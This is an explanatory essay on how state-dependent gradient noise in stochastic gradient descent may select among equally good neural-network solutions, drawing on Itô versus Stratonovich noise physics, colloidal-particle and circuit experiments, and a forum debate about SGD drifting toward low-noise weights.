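# What the physics of state-dependent noise predicts about the solutions stochastic gradient descent prefers

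## How gradient noise can choose between equally good networks

Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. A network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. Its error on the i-th of N training examples is ℓᵢ(θ), for instance half the squared difference between its output and the right answer. The loss L(θ) is the average of these errors. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

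Computing that gradient on all the data at every step is expensive. SGD draws a random batch (or minibatch) of B examples, averages the gradients of those examples alone, and moves the weights:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ĝₖ

Here ĝₖ is the batch gradient at step k, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single batch gradient differs from it by a random amount, the gradient noise. The strength of this noise depends on the current weights. Physicists call such noise multiplicative, and it can change where a system ends up. In a network with many equally good settings of the weights, it could therefore determine which one training finds. Machine-learning researchers use the term implicit bias for any tendency of a training algorithm to prefer some solutions over others with the same loss.

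### A curve of equally good solutions

A simple example is a network with two weights, u and v, that outputs uvx for an input x. It is trained on two examples, where the correct output is 1 for input 1 and 2 for input 2. The loss is (5/4)(uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. This holds at u = v = 1, at u = 4, v = ¼, and at every other point on the hyperbola, so the loss alone gives no reason to prefer one of these solutions over another.

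Large networks have the same freedom on a far greater scale. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights (output equals right answer), and each independent equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, turned this count into a theorem. If a network with smooth activation functions has n weights and learns d examples with one output each, and n is larger than d, then the zero-loss settings generically form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, provided there are any. "Generically" means after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. A million weights and 50,000 examples would leave a surface of 950,000 dimensions. Such a surface is a manifold of minima. (In the two-weight network both examples demand the same thing, uv = 1, so they count as one constraint and leave a curve.)

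Cooper could guarantee zero-loss parameter settings only for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, though *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests they exist at much smaller widths. For shallow networks that learn to reproduce a target network, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) finds isolated minima when the two networks have the same number of units, and a manifold of infinitely many minima when the learner has even one more. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) finds that one extra neuron in each layer is enough to join separate minima into a single zero-loss manifold.

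A curved path of low loss can connect two solutions even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review experiments and proofs in which such paths exist. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, started many SGD runs from the same point and found that they ended in separate clusters, all with zero training error, with higher loss on the interpolation paths between them. This result does not rule out curved low-loss paths between the clusters. Whether or not such paths exist, the loss alone does not determine which solution SGD reaches.

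### Noise that changes with the weights

The gradient covariance Σ(θ) measures how much the examples disagree about which way to move:

Σ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

(The Σᵢ on the right is an ordinary sum over examples.) The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the gradient for each weight, and their sum, the trace, measures how much the gradients vary across examples overall. Averaging over B independently drawn examples divides the covariance by B, so a batch gradient has covariance C = Σ/B.

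In the two-weight network, the first example has the gradient (uv − 1)(v, u) and the second has four times that. Their average is 2.5(uv − 1)(v, u), and the two gradients differ from it by 1.5(uv − 1)(v, u) with opposite signs. The trace of Σ, which is the total gradient variance, is therefore 2.25(uv − 1)²(u² + v²). The settings u = 2, v = 1 and u = 8, v = ¼ both give the output 2x and a loss of 1.25, but the total gradient variance is 11.25 at the first and about 144 at the second. The variance is zero everywhere on the hyperbola uv = 1.

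In general, minibatch noise vanishes when a network fits every example exactly. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves this in a few lines. If no example's error can be negative and the loss is zero, then every example's error is at its minimum, so every example's gradient is zero. The gradient of any minibatch is therefore also zero, and SGD stops changing the network.

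When examples contradict each other, the gradient noise persists at the minima. Suppose both examples have the input 1, but one has the answer 0 and the other 2. The loss is lowest when the network predicts their average, 1, so the minima again satisfy uv = 1, with a loss of ½. The trace of Σ is now u² + v². Along the curve of minima, it equals 2 at u = v = 1 and about 16 at u = 4, v = ¼.

This small example shows how noise can favour one solution over others that fit equally well. Every batch gradient here has the form g·(v, u), where g is a number that depends on the batch, so one SGD step changes the imbalance u² − v² to (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²). Gradient descent on the full data has g = 0 on the curve and stays wherever it arrives. SGD with batches of one has g = 1 or g = −1 there, so it repeatedly leaves the curve and returns, and each step off the curve shrinks the imbalance slightly, whatever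 the sign of g. At a small learning rate, the weights drift slowly along the curve towards u = v. With the consistent data set, g goes to zero as the fit becomes exact, and the weights stop wherever they are on the curve.

### The continuous-time equation

The physicist's tools apply to motion in continuous time, so theorists replace the sequence of steps with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion with a deterministic part and a random part. The standard one for SGD is

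dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ(θ)/B) dW

Time t is scaled so that one training step lasts η. The first term, the drift, is steady motion down the slope of the loss. In the second term, W is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion. Over a short time dt, each component of dW is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance dt, independent of everything earlier. The matrix square root gives these random steps the shape and strength of the gradient noise.

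If ∇L and Σ are held at their starting values for a time η, the equation changes the weights with the same mean and covariance as one step of SGD. The drift moves the weights by −η∇L, and the random term contributes a covariance of (ηΣ/B) × η = η²Σ/B. The SGD step is −ηĝ, which has mean −η∇L and, because ĝ has covariance Σ/B, covariance η²Σ/B. With η = 0.1, B = 1 and a gradient variance of 4 for some weight, both give that weight a variance of 0.04 per step. The learning rate appears under the square root because a unit of time holds 1/η steps, each adding η²Σ/B, so the variance added per unit of time is ηΣ/B, which falls with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch.

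Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, extended the agreement over one step to a fixed stretch of training time. They proved that the average of any reasonably smooth quantity under the SDE differs from its average under SGD by at most a constant times η, as long as the gradients do not change too abruptly. The theorem concerns averages over many runs, so an individual SGD run need not resemble an individual path of the SDE. The constant can also grow with the length of training, and at a fixed learning rate the approximation can fail outright. Schmid and Murray (2026) point out in *Stochastic learning flow* that SGD becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss reaches 2/η, and that SDE models do not reproduce this instability.

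Since each run is random, the useful object is often the whole cloud of runs. Let p(w, t) be the density of that cloud for a single weight w at time t. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how it changes:

∂p/∂t = ∂/∂w (L′(w) p) + ∂²/∂w² (D(w) p), with D = ηC/2 = ηΣ/(2B)

Runs never appear or vanish, so the density of runs at a point changes only when the flows in and out differ. The first term is the flow down the slope of the loss, and the second is the spreading caused by the noise, at a rate set by the diffusion D. The derivation in *Lecture notes* (2026) needs only the mean and variance of a very short move, because these fully determine a Gaussian kick. D is inside both derivatives because the noise strength in each SGD step depends on the weights at the start of the step, which physicists call the Itô integration rule.

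If D is the same everywhere, the cloud settles into a density proportional to exp(−L/D), the Boltzmann distribution of a particle at a fixed temperature. Two points with equal loss then have equal density, which makes constant noise a useful benchmark. Even with constant noise, though, a wide valley holds more of the cloud than a narrow one of the same depth.

### Sharpness

We can measure how narrow a minimum is by its sharpness, defined here as the trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along different directions, and the trace is their sum. Shifting every weight at a minimum by an independent random amount with a small variance s² raises the loss on average by about s²/2 times the sharpness. With the consistent data set, the two-weight network has a sharpness of 2.5(u² + v²) on its curve of minima, which is 5 at u =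 v = 1 and about 40 at u = 4, v = ¼.

The factor u² + v² turned up in the gradient variance too, and many theoretical papers go further and treat the noise covariance as simply proportional to the Hessian. Ziyin and colleagues object that this cannot hold at an exact fit, where the noise vanishes and the curvature does not. The difference has consequences. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, compared constant noise with noise whose strength scales with the loss, for a manifold with two directions leading off it, of curvatures λ₁ and λ₂. Constant noise, as it becomes weak, gives a density along the manifold proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂). Loss-scaled noise, as the learning rate comes down to a certain threshold, gives one over the arithmetic-geometric mean, a kind of average that reacts less when only one curvature is small. Set a point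 with curvatures 1 and 0.01 against one with curvatures 1 and 1, and the first is ten times as likely under constant noise but only about 3.8 times as likely under the loss-scaled kind. So "SGD finds flat minima" is an incomplete statement until one says flat in what sense. (Wojtowytsch's noise is also equally strong in all directions, which real gradient noise is not.)

### Weights, functions and goals

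Everything so far concerns a network's weights. People who worry about what a network has learned are asking a different question, and the two are easy to confuse.

Every setting along the curve uv = 1 computes the same function, f(x) = x, so the slow movement towards u = v makes the solution flatter without changing the network's output on any input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue such redundancies in common architectures. For a ReLU unit, which passes on positive signals and outputs zero otherwise, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In the attention layers of a language model, multiplying one set of weights by an invertible matrix and another set by a compensating matrix also leaves the output unchanged. Huang and Deng note that ReLU-type rescaling can change the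 curvature arbitrarily without changing the outputs.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits at many learning rates and batch sizes, with twenty runs for each. Stronger noise led on average to flatter final solutions, as measured by the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues rather than the trace, but test accuracy varied only slightly. Some flattening also occurred after they switched the noise off, and they attributed part of it to ReLU rescaling.

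Other manifolds of minima contain networks that compute different functions. Suppose a network outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ encodes the shape of an object and x₂ the colour of its background, and that in every training example the two numbers are equal and the right answer is their common value. Any weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fit perfectly. On a new input where shape and background disagree, a network with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape, while one with weights (0, 1) uses only the background. Every training example pushes θ₁ and θ₂ by the same amount, so gradient noise cannot change their difference, and the initial weights alone determine which solution SGD reaches. Gradient noise can select among the minima on a manifold only if the structure of the network lets random kicks add up to motion along it.

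"Goes by shape" is a third kind of description. It names a heuristic, a rule that summarises what the function does across many inputs, including inputs absent from training. For a system that acts, the equivalent may be a goal. If a robot's charger always stood beside a red door during training, "heads for the charger" and "heads for the red door" fit its training behaviour equally well, and one has to move the charger away from the door to tell them apart. Two networks that compute the same function must follow the same heuristic, but so can two networks whose functions differ, say in how confident their answers are.

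So a result about weights does not by itself establish anything about functions, and a result about functions may or may not establish anything about the heuristic or goal. For each case, we ask what gradient noise makes more likely among networks with equally low loss: which weights, which input-output function, and which heuristic or goal.

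## A random walker and a colloidal particle in uneven noise

State-dependent noise is easiest to study in a system with one coordinate and no loss function, where nothing except the noise can favour one position over another. Volpe and Wehr (2015), in *Dynamical systems with multiplicative noise*, simulate such a system: a walker on a line between reflecting walls at 0 and 100. At every time step Δt the walker moves left or right with equal probability:

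xₙ₊₁ = xₙ ± σ√Δt

If σ is the same everywhere, the walker ends up equally likely to be anywhere in the box. If σ depends on the position x, it changes as the walker moves during a step, so the model needs an integration rule that specifies where to evaluate it. The rule can use σ at the start of the step (Itô, as in SGD), halfway along (Stratonovich), or at the end (anti-Itô, also called isothermal or Hänggi-Klimontovich).

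### From the rule to a drift, and from the drift to a density

It seems that the choice should stop mattering once the steps are short enough, since the three positions then almost coincide. A Taylor expansion shows why it still matters. Let the walker evaluate σ at xₙ + αΔx, where Δx is the step and α is 0, ½ or 1 for the three rules. For a short step,

σ(xₙ + αΔx) ≈ σ(xₙ) + α σ′(xₙ) Δx

To first order Δx is ±σ√Δt, with the same sign as the step itself. Multiplying the whole expression by ±√Δt makes the two signs in the second term cancel:

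xₙ₊₁ ≈ xₙ ± σ√Δt + α σσ′ Δt

The last term, the noise-induced drift, always points towards larger σ. It is proportional to Δt, like the displacement from an ordinary velocity. Halving the time step therefore halves the drift per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total drift over a given time stays the same. In terms of the diffusion coefficient D = σ²/2, the drift velocity is α dD/dx.

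A walker at x = 50 takes a step of size σ = 1 + x/100, with Δt = 1. The start rule evaluates σ where the step begins, so the walker moves 1.5 in either direction. The end rule evaluates σ where the step lands, so a step s to the right must satisfy s = 1 + (50 + s)/100, which gives about 1.515, while a step to the left is about 1.485. The average displacement under the end rule is about 0.015 to the right, which matches σσ′ = 1.5 × 0.01. The midpoint rule gives half that displacement.

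The long-run density p(x) follows from the Fokker-Planck equation. Walls on both sides mean that the net flow must eventually be zero everywhere, so the drift and the spreading have to balance: α D′p = (Dp)′. Expanding the right-hand side leaves p′/p = (α − 1) D′/D, and therefore

p ∝ D^(α−1) ∝ σ^(2α−2)

*Langevin equation in heterogeneous landscapes* (Pacheco-Pozo, Balcerek and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same formula for a box with reflecting walls. Suppose σ doubles, steeply but smoothly, from the left half of the box to the right half.

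| Rule | σ evaluated at | Noise-induced drift | Long-run density | Quiet half to noisy half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itô (α = 0) | start of step | none | ∝ 1/σ² | 4 to 1 |
| Stratonovich (α = ½) | midpoint | ½ dD/dx | ∝ 1/σ | 2 to 1 |
| Anti-Itô (α = 1) | end of step | dD/dx | uniform | 1 to 1 |

So the walker with no drift spends 80% of its time in the quiet half, while the one with the strongest drift towards the noisy half spends equal time in both halves.

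Lançon, Batrouni and colleagues explain this in *Drift without flux* by counting crossings. If many walkers are spread evenly through the box, those that cross a given line from the left in one time step are half of the walkers within one step length of it, and the same holds on the right. Under the start rule, walkers on the noisy side take longer steps and can reach the line from farther away, so more walkers cross towards the quiet side than towards the noisy side. The quiet side fills up until its higher density balances the crossings. Under the end rule, the length of a step depends on where it finishes. Steps that finish on the line are equally long from both sides, so equal numbers cross and the walkers stay evenly spread.

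The distribution of particles also depends on how long one waits. Pacheco-Pozo and colleagues remove the walls and start every particle at the boundary between two regions. If σ is twice as large on one side, their formula gives a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 that a particle is on the noisy side under the three rules, and these probabilities stay constant over time. With walls, the long-run fractions are 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2. Under the end rule, then, particles are more numerous on the noisy side before they reach the walls.

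### One process, three notations

Adding the drift (α − α′)σσ′ converts an equation from rule α to rule α′ without changing the motion it describes. For instance, an anti-Itô equation with no drift term is equivalent to an Itô equation with drift σσ′, or to a Stratonovich equation with half that drift.

Kuroiwa and Miyazaki (2013), in *Brownian motion with multiplicative noises revisited*, conclude from this that no value of α is physically more natural than another. But *Itô versus Hänggi-Klimontovich* (2023) argues that the end-point rule suits some classical physical examples worse than either of the other rules. An experimenter can measure the total drift, which is the same under either position. Saying that a system "obeys" a certain rule means that the drift left after subtracting the drift due to known forces is a particular fraction of dD/dx.

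That leftover can determine whether a population grows or dies out. Pesce, McDaniel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamical Effects of Multiplicative Feedback on a Noisy System*, mention population growth with a noisy growth rate. Suppose a population x follows dx = 0.1x dt + 0.5x dW. Under the Stratonovich rule, a typical population grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1. Under the Itô rule, its rate is 0.1 − 0.5²/2 = −0.025, so it dies out. An SDE with multiplicative noise therefore gives no definite prediction until someone derives the rule from the underlying process or measures it.

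### What fixes the rule

Real noise is never uncorrelated in time. Each random push lasts for a short while, the correlation time, and the system moves during the push. If the noise strength depends on the state, it changes during the push too. Carrillo, Ibañes and colleagues explain in *Intrinsic noise-induced phase transitions* that the state therefore becomes correlated with the noise, so the product of the noise and its strength no longer averages to zero, even though the noise alone does. The resulting drift remains as the correlation time shrinks to zero, and in that limit it equals the Stratonovich drift. Mathematicians call this result the Wong-Zakai theorem.

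In a fluid at uniform temperature, by contrast, the same molecular collisions both kick a particle and slow it down. Its diffusion coefficient D is therefore tied to its friction coefficient γ by Einstein's relation D = kT/γ, where kT is the thermal energy. Without external forces, the equilibrium density must be uniform even if the friction varies from place to place. Of the three rules, only anti-Itô gives this result without an added drift term.

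One can also derive the drift from Newton's equation for a particle of mass m and velocity v. With F for the external force, rearranging that equation gives

dx = (FD/kT) dt + √(2D) dW − (mD/kT) dv

For a silica bead of radius 1 micrometre in water, Volpe and Wehr put the time in which the bead loses its momentum at 0.6 microseconds, far below the milliseconds of a typical experiment. It is tempting to set m to zero and drop the last term. But lighter particles move faster, and the average of mv² stays equal to kT however small the mass is. Integration by parts splits the last term into a piece proportional to mv, which does vanish with the mass, and the integral of (mv²/kT) D′ dt. Replacing mv² by its average kT leaves D′ dt. The limiting equation, in Itô form, is

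dx = (FD/kT) dt + (dD/dx) dt + √(2D) dW

*The Smoluchowski-Kramers limit of stochastic differential equations with arbitrary state-dependent friction* (Hottovy, McDaniel and colleagues, 2014) proves the limit in any number of dimensions, for friction and noise that vary independently of each other.

Farago (2017) gives a shorter argument in *Noise-induced drift in two-dimensional anisotropic systems*. Without external forces, the particle's average momentum does not change and the random kicks average to zero, so the total friction along the path must also average to zero. Since friction is weaker on one side, the particle has to travel farther on that side for the friction on the two sides to balance, and its average displacement is D′Δt.

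When the random force comes from outside, its strength s(x) has no fixed relation to the friction γ(x). Volpe and Wehr's version of the zero-mass limit then gives a drift of −s²γ′/(2γ³). This drift is zero when the friction is constant, which is the Itô case. It equals the full dD/dx when the heat-bath relation s² = 2kTγ holds. When s is constant and the friction varies, the drift is exactly half of dD/dx, the Stratonovich amount, even though the noise is uncorrelated.

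These categories can overlap. *Noise-induced drift in stochastic differential equations with arbitrary friction and diffusion* (2011) describes earlier proofs that, for constant friction, α is 0 but can become ½ when the noise is correlated. Values in between are possible if the mass and the correlation time go to zero together. Two small time scales that do not appear in an SDE can therefore determine its drift term.

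### Spheres near walls

A sphere in water diffuses more slowly near a wall because it has to squeeze fluid out of the gap. Lançon and colleagues used this effect to build a nearly force-free version of the walker. They placed polystyrene spheres of radius 1 micrometre between a flat disk and a slightly curved lens, in a mixture of ordinary and heavy water that cancelled the spheres' weight. The gap widened with distance from the point of contact, so the spheres diffused faster along the gap farther from that point. The team filmed a region centred 300 micrometres from the contact point, where the gap was about one and a half sphere diameters, and recorded the spheres' positions every three seconds, typically for a dozen hours.

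The spheres drifted towards the wider gap at about 2.2 nanometres per second, in agreement with the anti-Itô prediction, and did not drift in the perpendicular direction. A real outward flow at that speed would have emptied the frame in less than a day, but Lançon and colleagues saw no flow and no concentration gradient over a week or more. They also had to discard trajectories that began within 15 micrometres of the edge of the frame. Including them produced a false drift in the opposite direction, because fast spheres left the frame and were not counted in the average.

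Ronceray (2026) points out in *And yet it moves* that this drift is an average over particles selected by where they start. At equilibrium, a film of the particles looks statistically the same played backwards, so the particles now at a given spot will on average move towards the high-diffusion side, and on average they also came from there. In Ronceray's model channel, where diffusion rises linearly from 5% to 195% of its value at the centre, 82% of the particles that start at the centre first leave through the fast end. But 82% of those arriving at the centre for the first time also come from the fast end, so there is no net flow between equal reservoirs at the two ends. Farago and Ronceray agree about what a microscope records. Farago calls the drift "a very real physical phenomenon", meaning the displacement of the selected particles, while Ronceray writes that "it moves nothing", meaning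 that there is no current.

A second group of experiments included forces. In *Influence of Noise on Force Measurements*, Volpe, Helden and colleagues (2010) tracked a 1.31-micrometre sphere above a glass wall, where gravity pulled it down and electrostatic repulsion pushed it up. They recorded its height a thousand times a second for 200 minutes, using the light it scattered from a laser beam that reached only a short way into the water. They calculated the force from this recording in two ways. The first used the share of time the sphere spent at each height, which at equilibrium gives the force without an integration rule. The second multiplied the average velocity at each height by the friction.

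The two results disagreed by a few femtonewtons. At some heights they even had opposite signs, with the second method giving a push away from the wall where the actual force was a pull towards it. Subtracting the full anti-Itô drift, which is the friction times dD/dz, made the two results agree, while subtracting half of it or nothing did not. This is strong evidence because the true force comes independently from the height distribution, and dD/dz comes from the theory of flow near a wall without a fitted constant.

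Brettschneider, Volpe and colleagues (2010), in *Force measurement in the presence of Brownian noise*, repeated the test with spheres of radius 400, 655 and 1180 nanometres, made of three different materials. The full correction was right each time. The middle sphere has the same density and fitted repulsion as the sphere in the earlier paper, so the two papers may report the same measurement. The false force grows as the particle shrinks. They calculate that it would reach several piconewtons for an object the size of a large biomolecule, which is comparable to the elastic forces biophysicists measure in such molecules.

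Ronceray reanalysed another group's more recent recording of a sphere with a radius of 1.5 micrometres. At its most probable height, where the forces on it cancel, the sphere drifted away from the wall at 4 micrometres per minute, whether the recording was played forwards or backwards.

### Grains on a plate and noise in a circuit

Away from equilibrium, the density need not be uniform. Devauchelle, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of bouncing grains*, shook a disk 30 to 40 times a second and filmed a handful of quartz grains bouncing on it at random. In separate runs with large grains, the diffusion coefficient was about 20 square centimetres per second on a soft surface and 10 on a hard one. On a disk with both surfaces, the experiments supported a density inversely proportional to the diffusion coefficient, as under the Itô rule, which would make the density of grains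 about twice as high on the hard part. The disk gives the grains more energy in some places than in others, so their effective temperature varies and heat keeps flowing even after the density has settled. Kuroiwa and Miyazaki find the same outcome for a suspended particle with constant friction in a temperature gradient. The particle has no average drift, and its density is higher where it is cold.

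Pesce and colleagues changed the rule within a single system. Their circuit, a resistor and a capacitor driven by a noisy voltage, had a relaxation time of 100 microseconds. Without feedback, the average output voltage always returned to zero. They then added feedback by multiplying the input noise by a function of the output that rose fivefold as the output went from −80 to 160 millivolts. With a noise correlation time of 1.1 microseconds, the average output settled at 50 millivolts.

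The Wong-Zakai theorem would lead one to expect an even better match with the Stratonovich rule as the correlation time goes down. Pesce and colleagues reduced it in stages to 0.1 microseconds, and the resting voltage moved back towards zero instead. The cause was a delay of 0.4 microseconds in the feedback. As long as a random push lasts longer than the delay, the noise strength can respond to the push while it is still going on, which produces the Stratonovich drift. When the push is over before the feedback arrives, the noise strength depends only on the earlier state, as it does under the Itô rule. For a delay δ and a correlation time τ, they derived

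α = 0.5 / (1 + δ/τ)

They describe the change as one from Stratonovich to Itô, although by their own formula α goes from 0.37 to 0.10 over this range. In a second series, they held τ at 0.4 microseconds and lengthened the delay from 0.9 to 5.4 microseconds, which should lower α from 0.15 to 0.03. The measurements again agreed with the formula. A Stratonovich equation fitted to the circuit at τ = 1.1 microseconds would have predicted the wrong resting voltage at τ = 0.1 microseconds, even though the restoring force was the same and the measured noise strength at each voltage had barely changed.

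## The argument that SGD drifts toward low gradient noise

Water molecules hit a floating pollen grain harder where the water is warm, so the grain leaves warm regions quickly and lingers in cool ones. *SGD's Bias*, a 2021 AI Alignment Forum post by John Wentworth (johnswentworth), applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Gradient noise moves a network's weights much as the molecules move the grain, so SGD should drift towards weights where that noise is low. Wentworth suspected that this favours modular networks, but did not yet have evidence for it.

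The derivation starts from the SDE for SGD. Each batch gradient is an average over independently drawn examples, so several steps together add up to a roughly Gaussian displacement, as in Brownian motion. For many weights, with the diffusion matrix D = ηΣ/(2B), the Fokker-Planck equation is

∂p/∂t = ∇·[∇L p + ∇·(Dp)]

Wentworth applied the product rule to the last term:

∂p/∂t = ∇·[(∇L + ∇·D) p + D∇p]

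Here ∇·D is a vector whose i-th component is the sum of ∂Dᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ over j. It now stands beside the loss gradient and enters the equation in the same way. SGD therefore seems to have a second drift in addition to the one down the slope of the loss:

−∇·D = −(η/2B) ∇·Σ

For a step that averages n samples, Wentworth's post mistakenly gives a mean of η/n times the gradient, a variance of (η/n)²Σ and a duration of η/n. The correct values are η times the gradient, η²Σ/n and η. Wentworth's values are all too small by a factor of n, so the motion per unit of time is correct and the final formula still holds, with n as the batch size.

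### Air in a pile of rocks

Steven Byrnes, another forum member, doubted the physics. He argued that at uniform temperature, the air inside a pile of rocks is as dense as the air in the rest of the room. By the same reasoning, air should collect in the pile, because molecules deep inside cannot easily get out. Byrnes accepted that a temperature difference can concentrate the air, but not that any other cause of uneven diffusion would.

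Wentworth replied with a simpler model, a birth-death process. A system occupies one of a row of numbered states. It leaves state k at a rate λₖ and is then equally likely to move up or down by one. In the long run, moves from k − 1 to k must be as frequent as moves back, so

pₖ λₖ = pₖ₋₁ λₖ₋₁

A state that the system leaves twice as fast is half as likely.

In this model the rate depends on the state the system is leaving. If the rate instead depended on the passage between two neighbouring states and were the same in both directions, it would cancel from the balance, and all states would be equally likely. A rock pile at uniform temperature works this way, because a narrow pore slows the molecules going in as much as those coming out. But Wentworth noted, and Byrnes agreed, that in a temperature gradient hot molecules enter the cold region faster than cold ones leave it.

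Byrnes had also brought up a resistor connected to a diode at the same temperature. The voltage fluctuates more strongly when it has one sign than the other, but averages to zero. Wentworth guessed that the voltage might still spend more time at the sign where it fluctuates less, but this is wrong for a simple circuit with a fixed capacitance C. The equilibrium density of the voltage V in that circuit is proportional to exp(−CV²/2kT), which does not depend on the resistance, so the voltage spends equal time at both signs, much like air in and around the rocks.

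Temperature and the diffusion coefficient together do not determine where a particle spends its time. In *A Paradox of State-Dependent Diffusion and How to Resolve It*, Tupper and Yang (2012) simulated a particle bouncing among fixed discs at constant speed, in a box whose right half had twice the diffusion coefficient of the left. When the discs on the right were twice as large but left the same share of free space, the particle spent almost equal time in both halves (a ratio of 0.99). When 60% of the space was free on the left and 30% on the right, the particle spent half as much time on the right as on the left. The diffusion ratio was two in both cases, and the particle's speed, the counterpart of temperature, never changed.

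### Why plain SGD follows the Itô rule

The quartz grains on the shaken disk are a closer analogue for SGD than air at equilibrium is. Einstein's relation ties the random forces on an air molecule to its friction, but gradient noise comes from sampling data, so there is no reason to expect SGD to behave like the air. Devauchelle and colleagues attribute Chladni figures, in which sand gathers along the lines where a vibrating plate hardly moves, to the same random bouncing as that of the quartz grains.

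SGD calls for the Itô integration rule because it computes the gradient at the current weights before moving. It also draws each batch without regard to those weights, so the noise averages to zero given the current weights, and the mean step is exactly −η∇L. For a single weight, the midpoint and end-point rules would add ηD′/2 and ηD′ respectively to the mean step, a push towards higher noise that is absent from SGD. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) derives an Itô limit without assuming that the noise is Gaussian.

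In the limit of small steps, the choice of rule matters only if the noise doesn't vanish. At a fixed batch size, D = ηC/2 shrinks with η, and all three rules reduce to smooth descent of the loss. Theorists therefore let the gradient noise grow as the steps shrink. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, allow the noise covariance to grow in proportion to 1/η, which corresponds to lowering the learning rate and the batch size together. D then stays the same size, and SGD converges to an SDE.

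### Average motion and time spent

On a level stretch of loss, the mean SGD step is zero, so a weight has no average motion. Yet Wentworth's equation contains a drift of −D′. To see how both can be right, write out the flow of probability for a single weight:

J = −(Dp)′ = −D′p − Dp′

The first expression has no separate drift. The second splits the same flow into a drift towards low noise and ordinary spreading from crowded to empty places. A third form, −½D′p − √D(√D p)′, has half the drift. No measurement can favour one of these splits, because they describe the same flow. Wentworth's −D′ is the drift one must add to rewrite an Itô process in end-point notation.

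Between walls, SGD on a level loss has the same long-run density as the Itô walker, proportional to 1/D. Away from the walls its average step is zero, but a typical run still moves towards low noise. Ronceray also followed a drop of ink in the model channel, where the end-point rule holds. At first, the drop's mean position moves towards the fast side at speed D′, its median moves the same way at D′/2, and its peak moves the opposite way at D′/2. SGD lacks the end-point drift, so we subtract D′ from all three velocities. The mean then stays in place, while the median moves towards low noise at D′/2 and the peak at 3D′/2. Most runs end up with less noise than where they began, while a few travel far enough into the noisy region to keep the average position unchanged. Wentworth compared this to a gambler who maximises expected winnings on repeated bets, whose expected wealth grows without limit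 but who almost certainly goes broke.

The mean weight and the most likely weight also differ in a valley. If the loss is ½hw², each step multiplies the mean by 1 − ηh, however the noise varies, so the mean converges to the minimum at w = 0. Setting the probability flow to zero gives p′/p = −(hw + D′)/D, so the density peaks at w = −D′/h, on the side where the noise is weaker.

With several weights, Wentworth's term can also describe a real average motion. In the two-weight network with contradictory answers, every random kick points along (v, u), and

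Σ = ( v²  uv ; uv  u² ),  ∇·Σ = (u, v)

Wentworth's term is therefore −(η/2B)(u, v), which pulls both weights towards zero and makes the imbalance u² − v² decay at a rate of η/B. For batches of one, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η², as the direct calculation on the curve of minima also found. The two results agree because kicks along (v, u) do not change the imbalance to first order, so the spreading term D∇p cannot change its average and the drift term causes all of the decay.

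One forum member asked whether the formula represents a bias towards less variance among the gradients, and Wentworth said yes. That is true in this example, where ∇·Σ is half the gradient of the total variance u² + v². In general, though, ∇·Σ need not be the gradient of any function. Ronceray points out that the divergence of a diffusion matrix can circulate, for instance around a defect in a liquid crystal, in which case no effective potential can represent it. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (2023) finds that conventional SGD settles into a state with persistent currents through weight space. SGD as a whole may therefore not minimise any noise penalty.

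### How strong the effect is

Suppose η = 0.1, B = 100, and a weight's gradient variance is 1 and rises by 1 for every unit the weight moves. Wentworth's term is then 0.1/200 = 0.0005, and a loss gradient of 0.1 is 200 times as strong. In a valley of curvature 1, the most likely weight lies 0.0005 from the minimum, while the weight fluctuates with a standard deviation of √(D/h), about 0.022. The ratio of the displacement to this spread equals the ratio of the spread to D/D′, the distance over which the noise changes appreciably. The displacement therefore matters only in valleys flat enough for the weight to move between places with clearly different noise.

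Where the loss is perfectly level, a drift of 0.0005 covers one unit of distance in 2,000 units of time, or 20,000 steps. Large networks have many level directions along their manifolds of minima, and training runs can last that long, so the drift could add up there unless an exact fit has eliminated the noise.

Jonathan Uesato pointed out in the comments that finite steps also make training follow a modified objective. Like Wentworth's term, this correction is proportional to η, so at a fixed batch size it is inconsistent to keep Wentworth's term and ignore the correction.

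### Momentum

Many training runs add momentum, which means stepping along a running average of recent batch gradients:

mₖ₊₁ = βmₖ + (1 − β)ĝₖ,  θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηmₖ₊₁

With momentum β = 0.9, the noise from each batch lingers for about ten steps. Its strength is fixed when SGD computed the batch gradient, and later changes in the weights do not alter it. The Wong-Zakai theorem therefore does not justify using the Stratonovich rule here, even though the noise has a correlation time, because the theorem assumes that the noise's strength keeps adjusting to the current state.

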